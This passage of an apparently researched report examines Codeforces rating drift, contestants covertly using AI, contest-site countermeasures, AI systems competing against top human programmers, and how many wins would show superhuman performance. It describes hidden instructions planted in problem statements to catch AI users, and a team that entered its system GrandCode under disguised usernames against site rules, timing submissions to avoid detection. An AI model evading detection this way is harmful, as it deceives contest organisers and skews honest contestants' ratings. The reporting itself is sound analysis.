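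Changes to the rating rules can shift the scale suddenly. In May 2020 Codeforces lowered the starting rating to 1400 and began displaying new accounts at 0, adding the missing points over their first six rounds. In a thread started by the user YTAaronQwQ, commenters recall that tourist's rating went above 4000 in 2016 because of a mistake in the formula.

### Codeforces' two corrections

The Codeforces update rule would create points even if nobody joined or left, because the geometric mean of a contestant's expected and actual places is closer to the better of the two. In a round with two contestants of equal rating, each has an expected place of 1.5. Before any correction, the winner gains 108 points and the loser loses 87, so the round creates about 20 points.

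Mirzayanov describes two corrections. The zero-sum correction subtracts the average rating change, plus one more point, from each person's change. In the example, the winner now gains 96 and the loser loses 98, so the total falls by one point per person.

The top-group correction is based only on the highest-rated entrants. Mirzayanov sets the size of this group by a rule of thumb. If the group has gained an average of 6 points, everyone in the round loses another 6. The deduction can't exceed about 10 points, a limit Codeforces added after Round 327, in October 2015. If the top group has lost points, Codeforces deducts nothing.

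Together, the corrections remove up to about 11 points per participant in each round. They keep the top group's total rating steady as long as its average gain stays below 10 points, but they don't keep the average rating steady.

### Falling averages, rising records

In April 2020 a Codeforces user added up the rating changes in several recent rounds and concluded that ratings were deflating. The table gives the figures from BOOBA (2020), in *Codeforces rating deflation?*

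| Round | Participants | Average rating | Total change | Change per participant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 626, Division 1 | 788 | 2195 | −5,689 | −7.2 |
| 631, Division 1 | 1,273 | 2175 | −1,058 | −0.8 |
| 633, Division 1 | 1,392 | 2161 | −14,764 | −10.6 |
| 635, Division 1 | 1,406 | 2170 | −11,777 | −8.4 |
| 635, Division 2 | 14,830 | 1377 | −155,190 | −10.5 |

The two corrections produce losses of 0.8 to 10.6 points per participant. In a reply to BOOBA, one person objected that a few rounds within a few weeks are a small sample, and that top users' ratings had clearly risen over the years.

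Both observations can be true. The total fell by about 155,000 points in the Division 2 round, but about 520 newcomers losing 300 points each would account for the whole drop, leaving the regulars' average rating unchanged. The total is also a poor guide to what happened at the top. In Round 633 and the Division 2 half of Round 635, the deduction reached its 10-point limit, which happens only when the top group gained an average of at least 10 points each before the deduction. The highest-rated entrants as a group therefore broke even or gained in those rounds, while the average participant lost more than 10 points.

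Users have since found signs of deflation in the middle of the scale. Jarekczek (2022), in *Rating deflation in 2020 Div. 2*, noticed that a regular with 777 rounds had dropped by about 150 points during 2020, when the pandemic brought many new accounts. Every player Jarekczek found with more than 300 contests and a rating near 1525 had peaked by mid-2020. That fits deflation, but searching for veterans now rated near 1525 also selects players who have got worse.

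The best evidence about the top ratings is *First Ever Users to Reach Some Rating Milestones* (orz, 2022), which lists the first ten people to reach each rating.

| Rating | First person | Third | Fourth | Tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2800 | January 2012 | November 2012 | June 2013 | June 2015 |
| 2900 | March 2012 | February 2013 | April 2015 | December 2015 |
| 3000 | July 2012 | December 2014 | December 2015 | April 2016 |

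Three people reached 3000 in the two and a half years to the end of 2014, and seven more did so between December 2015 and April 2016. Some of the seven were veterans. Egor first passed 2750 in December 2012, took three more years to reach 2900, and passed 3000 a month later. It's unlikely that so many long-time competitors improved sharply within the same few months, so the same skill probably earned a higher rating than before. The limit on the top-group correction was introduced just before the rush to 3000 and would have let the top group's total rating grow. It can't be the whole explanation, because the rush to 2800 and 2900 had already begun in spring 2015.

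In a 2019 thread started by the user meme, one commenter compared the rating distribution at the time with the one from when the current system began, and saw no serious inflation except at the very highest level. Ratings seem to have inflated at the top and perhaps deflated somewhat in the middle, so no fixed adjustment in points converts every old rating into a new one.

The record rating rose for years. Tourist reached 3700 in January 2017 and 3821 in July 2021, according to Ashishgup, and passed 4000 in 2024, as De3b0o noted at the time. Rising records are weak evidence of inflation by themselves, since records can only go up and every contest is another chance to break them. But the leader's rating has since fallen. Benq led in May 2026 with 3792. *First Ever Users to Reach Some Rating Milestones Revised* (orz, 2022) shows that Benq was also the first person to reach that level (3784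 to 3797), and had done so by July 2021.

### Contestants who secretly use AI

Since about 2025, AI has been changing the rating scale used to measure it. *Rule Restricting the Use of AI* (Mirzayanov, September 2024) lets contestants use AI to translate a problem or complete routine code, but not to find the algorithm. In a comment below it, Mirzayanov acknowledged that an online contest can't strictly enforce all its rules.

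In Codeforces Global Round 29, in 2025, problem G was worth 4500 points and problem F 3000, yet more people solved G. SirOcylder's post describes many solutions to G from accounts that otherwise struggled. The organisers had tested the problems on several AI tools, but not on ChatGPT's €200-a-month plan, which could solve G. Um_nik, who coordinated the round, thought the worst effect was on honest contestants, many of whom skipped F, and sometimes even E, to try G because so many people had solved it. Codeforces removed many accounts and later recalculated the ratings, but Um_nik suspected that the removals had included some honest people.

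Users have estimated the scale of the problem from how far their own places moved after such removals:

- After the Good Bye 2025 round, ink65536 (2026), in *Goodbye 2025*, reported moving from 3141st to 3017th, which means that Codeforces had removed about 4% of the accounts ahead. Someone who moved from 604th to 568th had been behind a group in which 6% were removed.
- In a Division 2 round around the same time, Codeforces identified seven of the top ten as AI users, according to chenhongrui.
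- In May 2026 jerrywang0916 (2026), in *When will the ratings of problems and cheaters be calculated?*, counted 3,462 flagged results that still carried rating gains, roughly 4% of the entries in six rounds. Codeforces had not recalculated ratings for 36 days and nine contests.

These figures cover only the cases that Codeforces caught. A commenter on Um_nik's post described a case that the site almost certainly wouldn't catch. A contestant attempts a problem at their own level, gets the idea from a chatbot on a phone and writes the code by hand. The code matches their usual style, and they would have had an even chance of solving the problem without help.

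Users have reported the same problem at the top of the standings. DNR wrote that AI had solved at least seven problems in a Division 1 round, enough for fourth place or better if a contestant submitted the solutions quickly. DNR also wrote that AI-assisted accounts had finished above tourist in two Division 1 rounds in a row. A user guessed in a reply that more than a fifth of the top 100 in such rounds were still cheating after the removals. Neither account is a measurement, because DNR wrote before Codeforces had finished checking the round and the reply was only a guess.

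### Which way the bias runs

Undetected AI use lowers honest contestants' ratings. Suppose a site has 1,000 honest contestants and 40 AI-assisted accounts, which join at 1400 and climb to 2400. If each round only transfers points between contestants, the 40 accounts take 40,000 points, or 40 from each honest contestant. If Codeforces then bans the accounts without recalculating past rounds, the honest contestants don't get those points back. If the owners open 40 new accounts, they can take another 40 points from each honest contestant.

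The update rule gives the loss in a single round. In the upper part of the standings, it costs a contestant about

100 × log₁₀(place with the AI-assisted accounts / place without them)

If AI-assisted accounts push someone from 100th to 104th, their rating ends up about 2 points lower than it would have been. If a fifth of the accounts down to their place use AI, they finish 125th and end up about 10 points lower. This happens again in every round with new accounts of this kind, because honest contestants' ratings fall together, which leaves the gaps between them unchanged, and their expected places barely allow for opponents who appear to be beginners.

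Dropping one place lowers a rating far more at the very top. In the earlier example of tourist at 3503, winning added about 70 points and coming second took away about 15. A single AI-assisted account that pushed tourist from first to second would therefore leave tourist's rating about 85 points lower than a win would have.

The top-group correction offsets some of this. If AI-assisted accounts with low ratings take points from the top group, the group's gain shrinks, and so does the deduction that Codeforces applies to everyone. With deductions like those of April 2020, the correction would usually offset a loss of 2 points a round, but not most of a loss of 10. The protection also fails once AI-assisted accounts have high ratings, because their gains then count as the top group's gains and increase the deduction for everyone else.

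An AI system rated against these people also gets too low a rating. If everyone in the standings is rated 40 points too low, rank insertion rates the system exactly 40 points too low. If the standings still include AI-assisted accounts, the system also appears to lose to weak opponents. In the earlier field of 1,000 people rated 1600, four AI-assisted accounts would move a system from fifth place to ninth and lower its rating by about 120 points.

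The third reason is that problem ratings fall when AI-assisted accounts solve the problems. In the replies to chenhongrui, a Round 1061 author wrote that none of the strongest testers had solved a particular problem, which they rated at 2600 or more. Over 400 contestants solved it, and Codeforces rated it 2200. If the testers were right, a system's estimated rating rises too little when it solves the problem and falls too much when it fails, as happens with the hardest problems because of the 3500 limit. Another contestant thought the problem was far below 2600, so the testers may have misjudged it.

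### How the contest sites have responded

Codeforces now removes suspicious accounts during rounds as well as after them. In 2026 Vladosiya, a Codeforces staff member, explained a ban on a strong competitor who had climbed from candidate master to nearly 2500 in three rounds. The evidence included a hard problem solved in four and a half minutes and abrupt changes in coding style. Vladosiya said that absolute proof was impossible because Codeforces can see only the submissions, and that it would be overwhelmed by cheating if it didn't act on such warning signs.

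Some problem statements now contain invisible instructions that tell an AI to use an odd variable name, and Codeforces blocks any account whose code contains it, according to *The most annoying user of Codeforces in Tajikistan* (d1nOzavr1k, 2026). A reply to _ahat also points to an official channel for reporting cheaters. These measures catch careless users but do little against people who retype the problem or write the code themselves.

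The Japanese site AtCoder has gradually tightened its rules on AI. In 2024, in *Regarding Rule Changes in ABC Due to the Rise of Generative AI*, it said that AI use in its beginner contests had slightly "reduced the reliability of ratings". In a later notice, *Regarding Rule Changes in ABC and ARC Due to Technological Advancement*, it judged the overall effect on ratings not significant, but banned AI more strictly because users were unhappy. It exempted its top series, AGC, for which it planned to choose only problems that AI couldn't solve. In October 2025 it extended the restrictions to AGC. By August 2026, in *Generative AI Rule Changes for Short AHCs*, it was planning separate "Human Only" and "With AI" divisions for its long optimisation contests.

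### When a claim mixes two scales

Developers take time to test and announce a model, so readers often compare its rating with a leaderboard that may have changed since the model was tested. Gemini 3 Deep Think's rating of 3455, for example, comes from contests held in 2025. It implies a 7% chance of finishing above jiangly, who led in early 2025 at 3898, but a 13% chance of finishing above Benq in May 2026. A rating of 3455 would have missed the Codeforces top ten shortly before tourist passed 4000 in 2024, when tenth place was 3474, but would have ranked eighth in May 2026.

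We can't tell how much of that difference is drift, because strong people stopped competing and luck moves individual ratings a long way. On the Codeforces list, tourist was at 3541 shortly before Round 1094 and at 3428 about a month later. That 113-point fall need not be the result of AI-assisted accounts, since tourist lost 290 points in a single round in March 2018, long before any chatbot could solve such problems.

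A system rated on the earlier contests probably looks too strong beside the later leaderboard, because AI-assisted accounts may have lowered honest contestants' ratings between the two dates. If those ratings fell by 50 points, Deep Think's chance against Benq would drop from 13% to about 10%.

Comparisons between AI systems have the opposite problem. OpenAI's o3 was rated 2724 on contests from 2023 and 2024, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro was rated 3206 on contests from 2025. If ratings deflated by 50 points in between, V4-Pro would be rated about 3256 on o3's scale, and the 482-point gap would understate the progress.

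### Ways to anchor the scale

Batty recalculated Topcoder's entire rating history from 2001 to 2024 under one set of rules, using 817,969 individual results. Batty chose the settings that best predicted each round from the rounds before it. To allow for newcomers who arrive better prepared each year, the system raises the starting rating by about 51 points a year, from 1200 in 2001 to about 2370 in 2024.

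That would be a huge rise in skill, but the contest results give it little support. A round's results depend on the skill gaps between the people in it, so they can't directly show whether everyone has improved. The estimate depends on Batty's assumption about how regular competitors improve between rounds. The full system's average prediction error was 0.745, only about 1% lower than the 0.752 of a simpler system with a fixed starting rating. Elo-MMR, which its designers also ran over years of past contests, has the same limit.

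Recalculation is much better at undoing damage from accounts that Codeforces has caught. When Codeforces removes one from an old round, it has to recompute that round and every later one, since each round starts from the ratings the previous one produced. This returns the points that the account took.

Another way to anchor the scale is to include players whose skill never changes. The chess site Lichess happens to have some in the Maia bots, programs trained to play like humans of a given strength. The user who started the thread *why is there rating deflation on lichess* noticed that three of these bots had each lost more than 100 points in three years. If the bots hadn't changed, either the people with any given rating had become stronger, or the scale had lost points in some other way.

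Codeforces could do the same with an open AI model, kept at fixed settings and entered unofficially in every suitable round. The model couldn't have memorised the problems, because they would always be new. Detecting drift would still take many contests. If the model's performance ratings had a standard deviation of 400 points, its average over 50 contests a year would have a standard error of about 57, and the difference between two yearly averages would have a standard error of about 80. A drift would therefore have to be around 160 points to stand out from chance. Using several frozen models would help, especially at different levels, since ratings can spread out at the top while they fall in the middle. But if problem setters began designing problems to defeat AI, the models' ratings would fall even if human skill and the scale stayed the same.

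Fixed problems are harder to use for comparing years because each problem becomes public after its first contest. Existing problem ratings can't serve as an anchor, since each is based on the people who attempted the problem at the time. In April 2026, Codeforces updated problem ratings while the contestant ratings that jerrywang0916 had complained about were still due to be recalculated. Giving the same secret set of problems to comparable groups under supervision every few years would allow a real comparison, but somebody would have to recruit and pay the contestants.

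For a claim about a single system, the simplest remedy is to avoid comparing ratings from different years. The developer can use each person's rating from the day of the contest and run the same estimator on named top competitors over the same contests. Any drift or lost points then affect the system and the humans alike, so they mostly cancel out in the gap between the estimated ratings. The standings must date from after the removals, and the developer should repeat the calculation if Codeforces later removes more accounts.

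## What happened when AI systems competed against the best humans?

In a live contest, the AI system and the humans attempt the same new problems on the same day. The system can't have seen published solutions, and rating drift doesn't matter because readers can compare the scores directly. But a live result depends on who entered, how much computing power the developer used and who checked the score.

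In July 2025 an OpenAI system came second in a final against 12 human specialists. About a year later OpenAI won two such finals by wide margins. Other AI systems won contests in between and afterwards, some against much weaker fields.

### Second place at AtCoder in 2025

AtCoder's algorithm contests resemble Codeforces rounds, in which a program either solves a problem or doesn't. Its heuristic contests usually have one open-ended task each, such as planning efficient routes, for which nobody knows the perfect answer. Every valid program gets a score, and contestants spend hours trying to raise theirs.

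AtCoder invites 12 people per division to its World Tour Finals in Tokyo each year. For the 2026 algorithm final, it chose the people who earned the most points for top-30 places in its hardest contest series during 2025. Because the finalists did well over a whole year, they are a much stronger field than the entrants in an ordinary online round.

OpenAI sponsored the 2025 finals and entered a system in the heuristic division as an exhibition. Under the rules in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2025 Heuristic*, contestants had ten hours for one problem and had to wait five minutes between submissions, which allowed about 120 each. After the contest, AtCoder ran each contestant's last program on new inputs so that nobody could win by tuning it to the inputs used for the provisional ranking.

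The Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak, who competes as Psyho, won with 1,812,272,558,909 points to 1,654,675,725,406 for OpenAI's model, a lead of about 9.5%, according to Government Technology's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* (2025). The model led for most of the ten hours and finished ahead of the other 11 finalists. The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals* reported that it ran without human help under the same rules as the finalists. OpenAI didn't reveal which model it was.

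The 9.5% lead can't be converted into rating points, because the scoring units are specific to that one problem. The result also covers only heuristic programming. OpenAI's models weren't yet good enough to compete in the algorithm division, according to Understanding AI.

AI systems also entered AtCoder's ordinary online heuristic contests. In May 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI entered an agent in one with AtCoder's permission. Sakana AI's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems* reports that the agent came 21st among more than 1,000 people. After the World Tour Finals, the same agent won AtCoder Heuristic Contest 058 against 804 people. Sakana AI put the computing cost at $1,300 and called it the first known win by an AI agent in a major optimisation contest held in real time. Anyone can enter these online contests, so the size of the field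 doesn't show how many of the dozen best specialists took part.

### Student contests in 2025

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is the leading programming contest for school pupils. Contestants work alone on six problems over two days. Each problem is worth up to 100 points, split among subtasks, so a program that handles only the smaller inputs still earns part of the score. Each contestant can submit up to 50 programs per problem.

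An OpenAI system ranked sixth at the 2025 IOI, behind five of the 330 human contestants, according to OpenAI researcher Sheryl Hsu (cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest*, 2026). That put it at the 98th percentile. A year earlier, o1-ioi scored 213 points, which put it at the 49th percentile and narrowly short of a bronze medal.

OpenAI's ordinary models did less well on similar problems. *LiveOIBench* (Zou, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 403 problems from 72 past olympiad contests. The best, GPT-5, reached about the 82nd percentile of the human contestants, 16 points below OpenAI's competition result. The contests were different, so the gap doesn't measure exactly how much OpenAI gained from its competition set-up, but it suggests that a company's result in a showcase contest can be well above what its customers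 get from a single model.

In the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), teams of three university students share one computer. At the World Finals in Baku in September 2025, 139 teams had five hours to solve 12 problems. TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Google DeepMind Outshine Students at World’s Top Coding Contest* reports that AI entrants faced the same problems.

ICPC ranks teams by problems solved and then by penalty time, as Codeforces does in its lowest divisions, except that each failed attempt at a problem the team later solves adds 20 minutes instead of ten. The team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology solved nine problems. Its solving times totaled 943 minutes and nine failed attempts added 180, giving it a penalty time of 1,123 minutes and eighth place on the scoreboard of ICPC (2025).

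OpenAI's entry solved all 12 problems, while the best human team solved 11. GPT-5 solved 11 of the problems, and an experimental reasoning model solved the last and hardest one on its ninth submission. Eight failed submissions would have added 160 penalty minutes to a team's time, but the penalty couldn't have changed the order because nobody else solved all 12.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved ten problems in a total of 677 minutes, which would have placed it second, according to Google DeepMind (2025). That is about 68 minutes per problem, compared with 125 for the MIT team. Part of the difference probably comes from the model working on problems in parallel, which is harder for three students sharing one keyboard.

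According to company statements collected by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), Gemini competed remotely under the organisers' guidance, starting ten minutes after the students and with the same five hours. An OpenAI researcher later confirmed that OpenAI's models could run code but had no internet access. Neither system was an official contestant, so their places come from comparing their results with the human scoreboard.

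The ICPC and the IOI draw strong fields, but neither is open to the best adult competitors. Their human results are probably less affected by AI use than those on Codeforces, though. According to *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a study of AI use among competitive programmers, nobody supervises rated Codeforces contests, while people who depend heavily on AI are unlikely to get through the qualifying rounds for the ICPC and the IOI, which prohibit it.

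### GrandCode's three first places

Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) report in *GrandCode* that their system of the same name finished first in three Codeforces rounds within nine days in March 2026. They call it the first AI system to beat all human participants consistently in live contests.

GrandCode is a group of models built mainly on Alibaba's Qwen 3.5. One model makes a conjecture about the problem and checks it on small inputs, where a slow but reliable program can compute the right answer. The main model then writes a solution, and another model shortens long chains of reasoning so the main one can keep working. A test generator looks for inputs that make a candidate program fail. On hard problems, the system also keeps training during the contest, using its own test results as feedback.

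The test generator is important because contestants lose points for failed submissions. In a trial on 50 real Codeforces problems, programs that passed GrandCode's basic tests also passed the official tests on 42 problems. Adding tests designed to break the programs raised that to 48, and feedback from the failed submissions raised it to 50.

Li, Sun and colleagues give two scores for each round:

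| Round | Division | Length | Separate score | Joint score | Finished after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1087, 21 March | 2 | 2 h | 9,269 | 8,334 | 51 min |
| 1088, 28 March | 1 + 2 | 2 h 30 min | 16,511 | 15,008 | 1 h 41 min |
| 1089, 29 March | 2 | 2 h 15 min | 11,596 | 9,506 | 57 min |

The separate score is the total GrandCode would have earned if it had submitted each solution independently, as soon as that solution was ready. The joint score is what a single account earned with the full set of solutions. It is 935 to 2,090 points lower because the team delayed the full submission until the human contestants had nearly finished. Li, Sun and colleagues explain that Codeforces removes accounts it suspects of using AI and watches high-ranking accounts especially closely.

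The joint score is the right one to compare with people, because a human contestant has one account and loses points for every failed attempt on it. The team acknowledges that the separate score may leave out some penalties but expects the effect to be small, since GrandCode needed at most four attempts on any problem. Three failures at 50 points each would deduct 150 points, far less than the team lost by waiting. GrandCode also placed first on the joint score, so its claim doesn't depend on the more generous separate score.

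Two of GrandCode's three rounds were Division 2, which Codeforces rates only for weaker contestants. Stronger people can take part unofficially but have little reason to. Even the small Nvidia model Nemotron-Cascade 2 would have won about a third of the Division 2 rounds it attempted, so winning two of them doesn't show that GrandCode is better than the best humans.

Round 1088 was open to everyone, so most of the evidence comes from that one contest. Li, Sun and colleagues write in their introduction that GrandCode outperformed "multiple top-ranked legendary grandmasters" across the three rounds, but they don't name the grandmasters there. Some legendary grandmasters are rated hundreds of points below the best humans. Beating several of them is impressive, but it supports the claim that AI has surpassed "the strongest human programmers" only if some of the strongest entered.

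Entering GrandCode also broke the site's rule on AI use, and the team used a different, ordinary-looking username in each round. The organisers therefore couldn't agree on conditions with the team in advance or check how the system worked during the contest. For example, nobody outside the team could confirm that people played no part in choosing what to submit.

The lack of supervision also means that some of GrandCode's opponents were probably using AI themselves, which would have made first place harder to reach.

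### The AtCoder finals of 2026

AtCoder repeated its human-against-AI exhibition in 2026, this time in both divisions, and again with OpenAI as a sponsor. It announced the exhibition in advance on the contest pages and offered a "Humanity Prevails Award" of 600,000 yen to anyone who defeated the AI and finished first. One finalist, ksun48, gave "Lose gracefully to LLMs" as an ambition for the event.

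**The heuristic final**, which came first, again had a single problem but lasted two days. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* lists the same five-minute wait between submissions and a pause in submissions from 22:00 on the first day to 08:00 on the second. A machine can keep computing during the pause while people sleep, so the two may not have had equal working time.

OpenAI's system won easily, even though the organisers had chosen a problem designed to help humans succeed, according to Understanding AI. Psyho wrote that it had "completely demolished" the human competitors. Psyho guessed that people would have needed at least a few more days to match the AI's score, but stressed that this was hard to predict.

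Psyho, the only person known to have beaten an OpenAI system in this kind of final, did so the year before but wasn't among the 12 finalists listed in AtCoder's *Heuristic Finalists*. The list includes terry_u16, the human runner-up in 2025, and nikaj, who reports placing third that year. Psyho's absence probably didn't change who won, since Psyho measured the gap in days of work.

**The algorithm final** took place the next day and lasted seven hours. Under the rules in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm*, contestants earn points only for problems they solve completely, and they learn at once whether a submission is correct. Ties go to whoever reached the score in less time, with five minutes added for each failed attempt. Speed therefore can't make up for an unsolved problem, though it sometimes can on Codeforces.

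The AI solved all five problems and scored the maximum of 8,300 points. The best human, tour1st of China (a different person from tourist), scored 4,300. The Decoder reports that no human solved C or E. The other three problems, A, B and D, add up to 4,300 points (values below), so tour1st must have solved all of them.

| Problem | Points | OpenAI's system | tour1st |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | solved | solved |
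| B | 900 | solved | solved |
| C | 1,500 | solved | not solved |
| D | 2,500 | solved | solved |
| E | 2,500 | solved | not solved |
| Total | 8,300 | 8,300 | 4,300 |

Two hours into the contest, the system had made several failed attempts at the last two problems, D and E, though no human had solved more than one problem by then. It solved D after about three hours and E some time later. Borys Minaiev, a former ICPC world champion who works on OpenAI's reasoning models, said during the broadcast that D and E were much harder than any AtCoder problem the team had seen. In the team's tests on earlier contests, the system had usually solved every problem in under an hour.

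The AI needed hours to solve D, so quick typing can't explain its win. A human also solved D, so the best people could solve it within seven hours, but C and E were beyond them that day. The AI would still have won without its points for E, since the other four problems were worth 5,800 points.

The field was the strongest in any of these algorithm contests. AtCoder's *Algorithm Finalists* lists tourist at 3797, ksun48 at 3670, ecnerwala at 3619 and jiangly at 3607, with the lowest-rated of the 12 at 3019. These ratings use AtCoder's own scale, so they can't be compared directly with Codeforces ratings. But jiangly, tourist and turmax were in the Codeforces top ten in May 2026, and AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm(Open Contest)* names maroonrk, who was fifth on that list, as the problem writer.

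Some of the best people were still missing, including Benq, who led Codeforces at the time but isn't on AtCoder's list of finalists. Tour1st finished above four people with higher AtCoder ratings, which also shows how much luck affects a single contest, even among experts. One of those four might have scored more than 4,300 on another day, but to catch the AI, that person would have had to solve both C and E as well as everything tour1st solved, and do it faster.

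OpenAI's system had no internet access. Minaiev described it as a model comparable to GPT-5.6, with a small program around it that lets it use more computing power during the contest. AtCoder's contest page sets no limit on that computing power, and OpenAI's description doesn't include the amount used. Minaiev said that six months earlier OpenAI couldn't have solved most of these problems.

These results are better supported than a developer's own report usually is. AtCoder set the problems, its server judged the programs, and its organisers presented OpenAI with two "humanity surrenders" awards. OpenAI had an interest in the event as a sponsor, but a sponsor has little room to influence the outcome of the algorithm final because an automatic judge scores the programs.

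### The 2026 olympiad for school pupils

In August 2026 a team at Nvidia ran Nemotron-3-Ultra-CC on the IOI problems during the contest in Tashkent. It scored 535.4 out of 600. The best human, Xu Qiwen of China, scored 498.27 in a field of nearly 400 people from more than 90 countries and regions, according to Global Times' *China tops medal table at International Olympiad in Informatics* (2026). The threshold for a gold medal was 361.12.

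The contest had two five-hour sessions with three problems each. As Ginsburg and colleagues describe, the system worked within the contestants' time limits and submission limits and without internet access. For each problem it went through five rounds:

- In each of the first four rounds it wrote up to 200 programs, picked ten that differed from one another, and submitted those.
- The judge's scores on the subtasks then guided the next round, which tried to keep the points already earned and fill the gaps.
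- In the last round it wrote 1,000 programs, ranked them by running them on test inputs it had generated, and submitted the best ten.

That makes 50 submissions, the most the rules allow, chosen from as many as 1,800 programs per problem. IOI scoring suits this method because contestants lose nothing for a failed submission, gain nothing for speed, and keep their best score on each subtask. Students also have 50 submissions but can write only a few serious programs in five hours.

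Nvidia used up to 760 of its GB300 processors at once, or at most 7,600 processor-hours over ten hours of contest time. Ginsburg and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison holds time and submissions equal but not resources. They also prepared the system specifically for this contest, in part by choosing training data and settings based on how well they worked on the 2025 IOI problems.

After the contest, the team ran a more general version of the system on the same problems five times. The scores averaged 521.72 and ranged from 495.0 to 545.8, so the lowest was about three points below Xu's 498.27. The live win fairly reflected the system's ability, but luck could have changed its narrow first place to second, whereas that was never likely in the AtCoder algorithm final.

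The highest score in a field of 400 usually depends partly on luck, though perhaps less in Xu's case, since Xu called the first day "not ideal" and the second a comeback.

The IOI organisers didn't supervise the run, and the system wasn't an official contestant, so readers rely on Nvidia for the score and the conditions. However, the company says it used the same submission platform as the pupils and plans to release the model, along with code for running and evaluating it.

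The IOI contestants were also much younger than the AtCoder finalists. Several of those finalists had competed at the IOI years earlier, including tour1st in 2022, and had kept practising. Nvidia's claim to be the first to outscore the top human on an IOI problem set is therefore about the best school pupils, who are excellent but not the strongest programmers in the world.

The next major student contest was the ICPC World Finals, scheduled for 15 to 20 November 2026 in Dubai. Any AI results from it would be more recent than everything described here.

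### How the conditions compare

The table covers the contests in which an AI system finished first or second, or would have. "Equal time" means that the AI system and the humans had the same number of hours. No organiser or developer has reported limiting an AI system to the humans' computing power, and a system running on hundreds of processors can do far more in an hour than a person with a laptop.

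Rules count as "set in advance" if they allowed AI systems to take part and the organisers published them before the contest, or if the developer followed the existing rules for human contestants with the organisers' knowledge. First place in any of these contests gives a lower bound on a system's rating but no upper bound.

| Contest | AI system's place | World's strongest humans present? | Equal time? | Rules set in advance? |
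|---|---|---|---|---|
| AtCoder heuristic final, 2025 | 2nd, behind Psyho | Yes, 12 qualified specialists | Yes, 10 hours | Yes |
| ICPC World Finals, 2025 | OpenAI level with 1st, Google with 2nd | No, student teams only | Yes, 5 hours | Yes |
| AtCoder Heuristic Contest 058 | 1st, Sakana AI | Uncertain, open online field of 804 | Yes, in real time | AtCoder's usual contest rules |
| Codeforces Rounds 1087 and 1089, 2026 | 1st, GrandCode | No, Division 2 | Yes, but with delayed submissions | No, the site forbids AI entrants |
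| Codeforces Round 1088, 2026 | 1st, GrandCode | Uncertain, some legendary grandmasters | Yes, but with delayed submissions | No, the site forbids AI entrants |
| AtCoder heuristic final, 2026 | 1st, OpenAI | Mostly, but without Psyho | Yes, 2 days with an overnight pause | Yes |
| AtCoder algorithm final, 2026 | 1st, OpenAI | Mostly, but without Benq | Yes, 7 hours | Yes |
| IOI, 2026 | Level with 1st, Nvidia | No, school pupils only | Yes, two 5-hour sessions | Contestants' rules, but unsupervised |

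## How many contests would it take to show superhuman performance?

OpenAI's system beat all 12 human finalists in AtCoder's 2026 algorithm final, and Nvidia's outscored every school pupil at the IOI, but each result comes from a single contest. To judge how much such wins prove, let p be the chance that the system finishes above the best human present. A system that is better than the best human on average has a p above 0.5, and one that beats the best human almost every time has a p of at least 0.95.

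### What a run of wins proves

Suppose a system enters n contests and wins them all. If the contests are independent, the chance of that happening is pⁿ. Long runs are unlikely when p is low, so we can rule out every value of p that gives the run less than a 5% chance. The lowest value left is the one-sided 95% lower bound:

lower bound = 0.05^(1/n)

The last column of the table uses the win formula to turn each bound into a rating gap.

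| Wins in a row | Lower bound on p | Equivalent rating gap to the best human |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 511 points behind |
| 3 | 0.37 | 94 points behind |
| 5 | 0.55 | 34 points ahead |
| 10 | 0.74 | 183 points ahead |
| 29 | 0.90 | 385 points ahead |
| 59 | 0.95 | 513 points ahead |

Four straight wins give a lower bound of 0.47 on a system's win rate, so it needs five to show that it is better than even and 59 to show that it wins at least 95% of the time.

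Each loss makes the test longer. Seven wins out of eight are enough to show that a system wins more than half the time, and so are nine out of 11. To show that it wins at least 95% of the time, a system that loses once needs 93 contests, and one that loses twice needs 124. Even a system that truly wins 99% of the time has only a 55% chance of winning 59 in a row, the number required with no losses.

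GrandCode's three first places on Codeforces give a bound of 0.37 if we count them all. Only one of those rounds was open to top-rated contestants, and counting it alone gives a bound of 0.05. OpenAI's two wins at the 2026 AtCoder finals were in different kinds of programming, but pooling them gives 0.22.

These bounds are far below the most likely values of p because they ignore the margin of victory. OpenAI's system scored nearly twice as many points as the best human in the algorithm final, which is much stronger evidence than a win by one point. But to convert that margin into a probability, we would need to know how much scores vary between finals, and a single final can't show that. OpenAI could provide some of that information by fully publishing its test runs on earlier contests.

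Finishing above everyone is also harder than finishing above any one person. By the May 2026 Codeforces ratings, a system rated 3792 would have an even chance against Benq, but it would need about 3980 for an even chance of beating all the top ten in the same contest.

### What breaks the calculation

The bound assumes that the contests are independent. Suppose a system wins whenever a problem setter's style suits it and loses otherwise, and that half of all setters suit it, so its p is 0.5. It would win all five contests by five different setters about 3% of the time. If one setter wrote all five, it would win them all half the time, so five wins would be no stronger evidence than one.

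The contests also need comparable fields. When the fields differ, the bound applies to the average chance of winning across those contests. If two of five wins came in Division 2 rounds, the bound on that average is still 0.55, but the bound from the three wins against strong fields alone is 0.37.

The most damaging error is reporting only selected results. A system with a 50% chance of winning each contest has a 25% chance of winning five in a row at some point in 20 contests. A developer who announces only that streak would seem to have passed a test that such a system should pass 3% of the time. Stopping as soon as the record looks good has a similar effect, so the developer has to set the number of contests beforehand.

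### The cost of proving a small lead

A developer could instead average the system's performance ratings and test whether the average is above the best human's rating. Let s be the standard deviation of the performance ratings and L the system's true lead. The number of contests needed is about

n = ( (1.645 + 0.842) × s / L )²

The 1.645 limits the chance of a false positive to 5%. The 0.842 gives the test 80% power, meaning it detects a real lead of that size four times out of five. With a spread of 300 points, detecting a 100-point lead takes ((1.645 + 0.842) × 300/100)² ≈ 56 contests.

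Counting only wins takes more contests. By the win formula, a competitor with a 100-point lead wins 64% of the time, and telling 64% from 50% takes about 77 contests.

| True lead | Chance of finishing ahead | Contests needed, using performance ratings | Contests needed, counting wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 57% | 223 | 300 |
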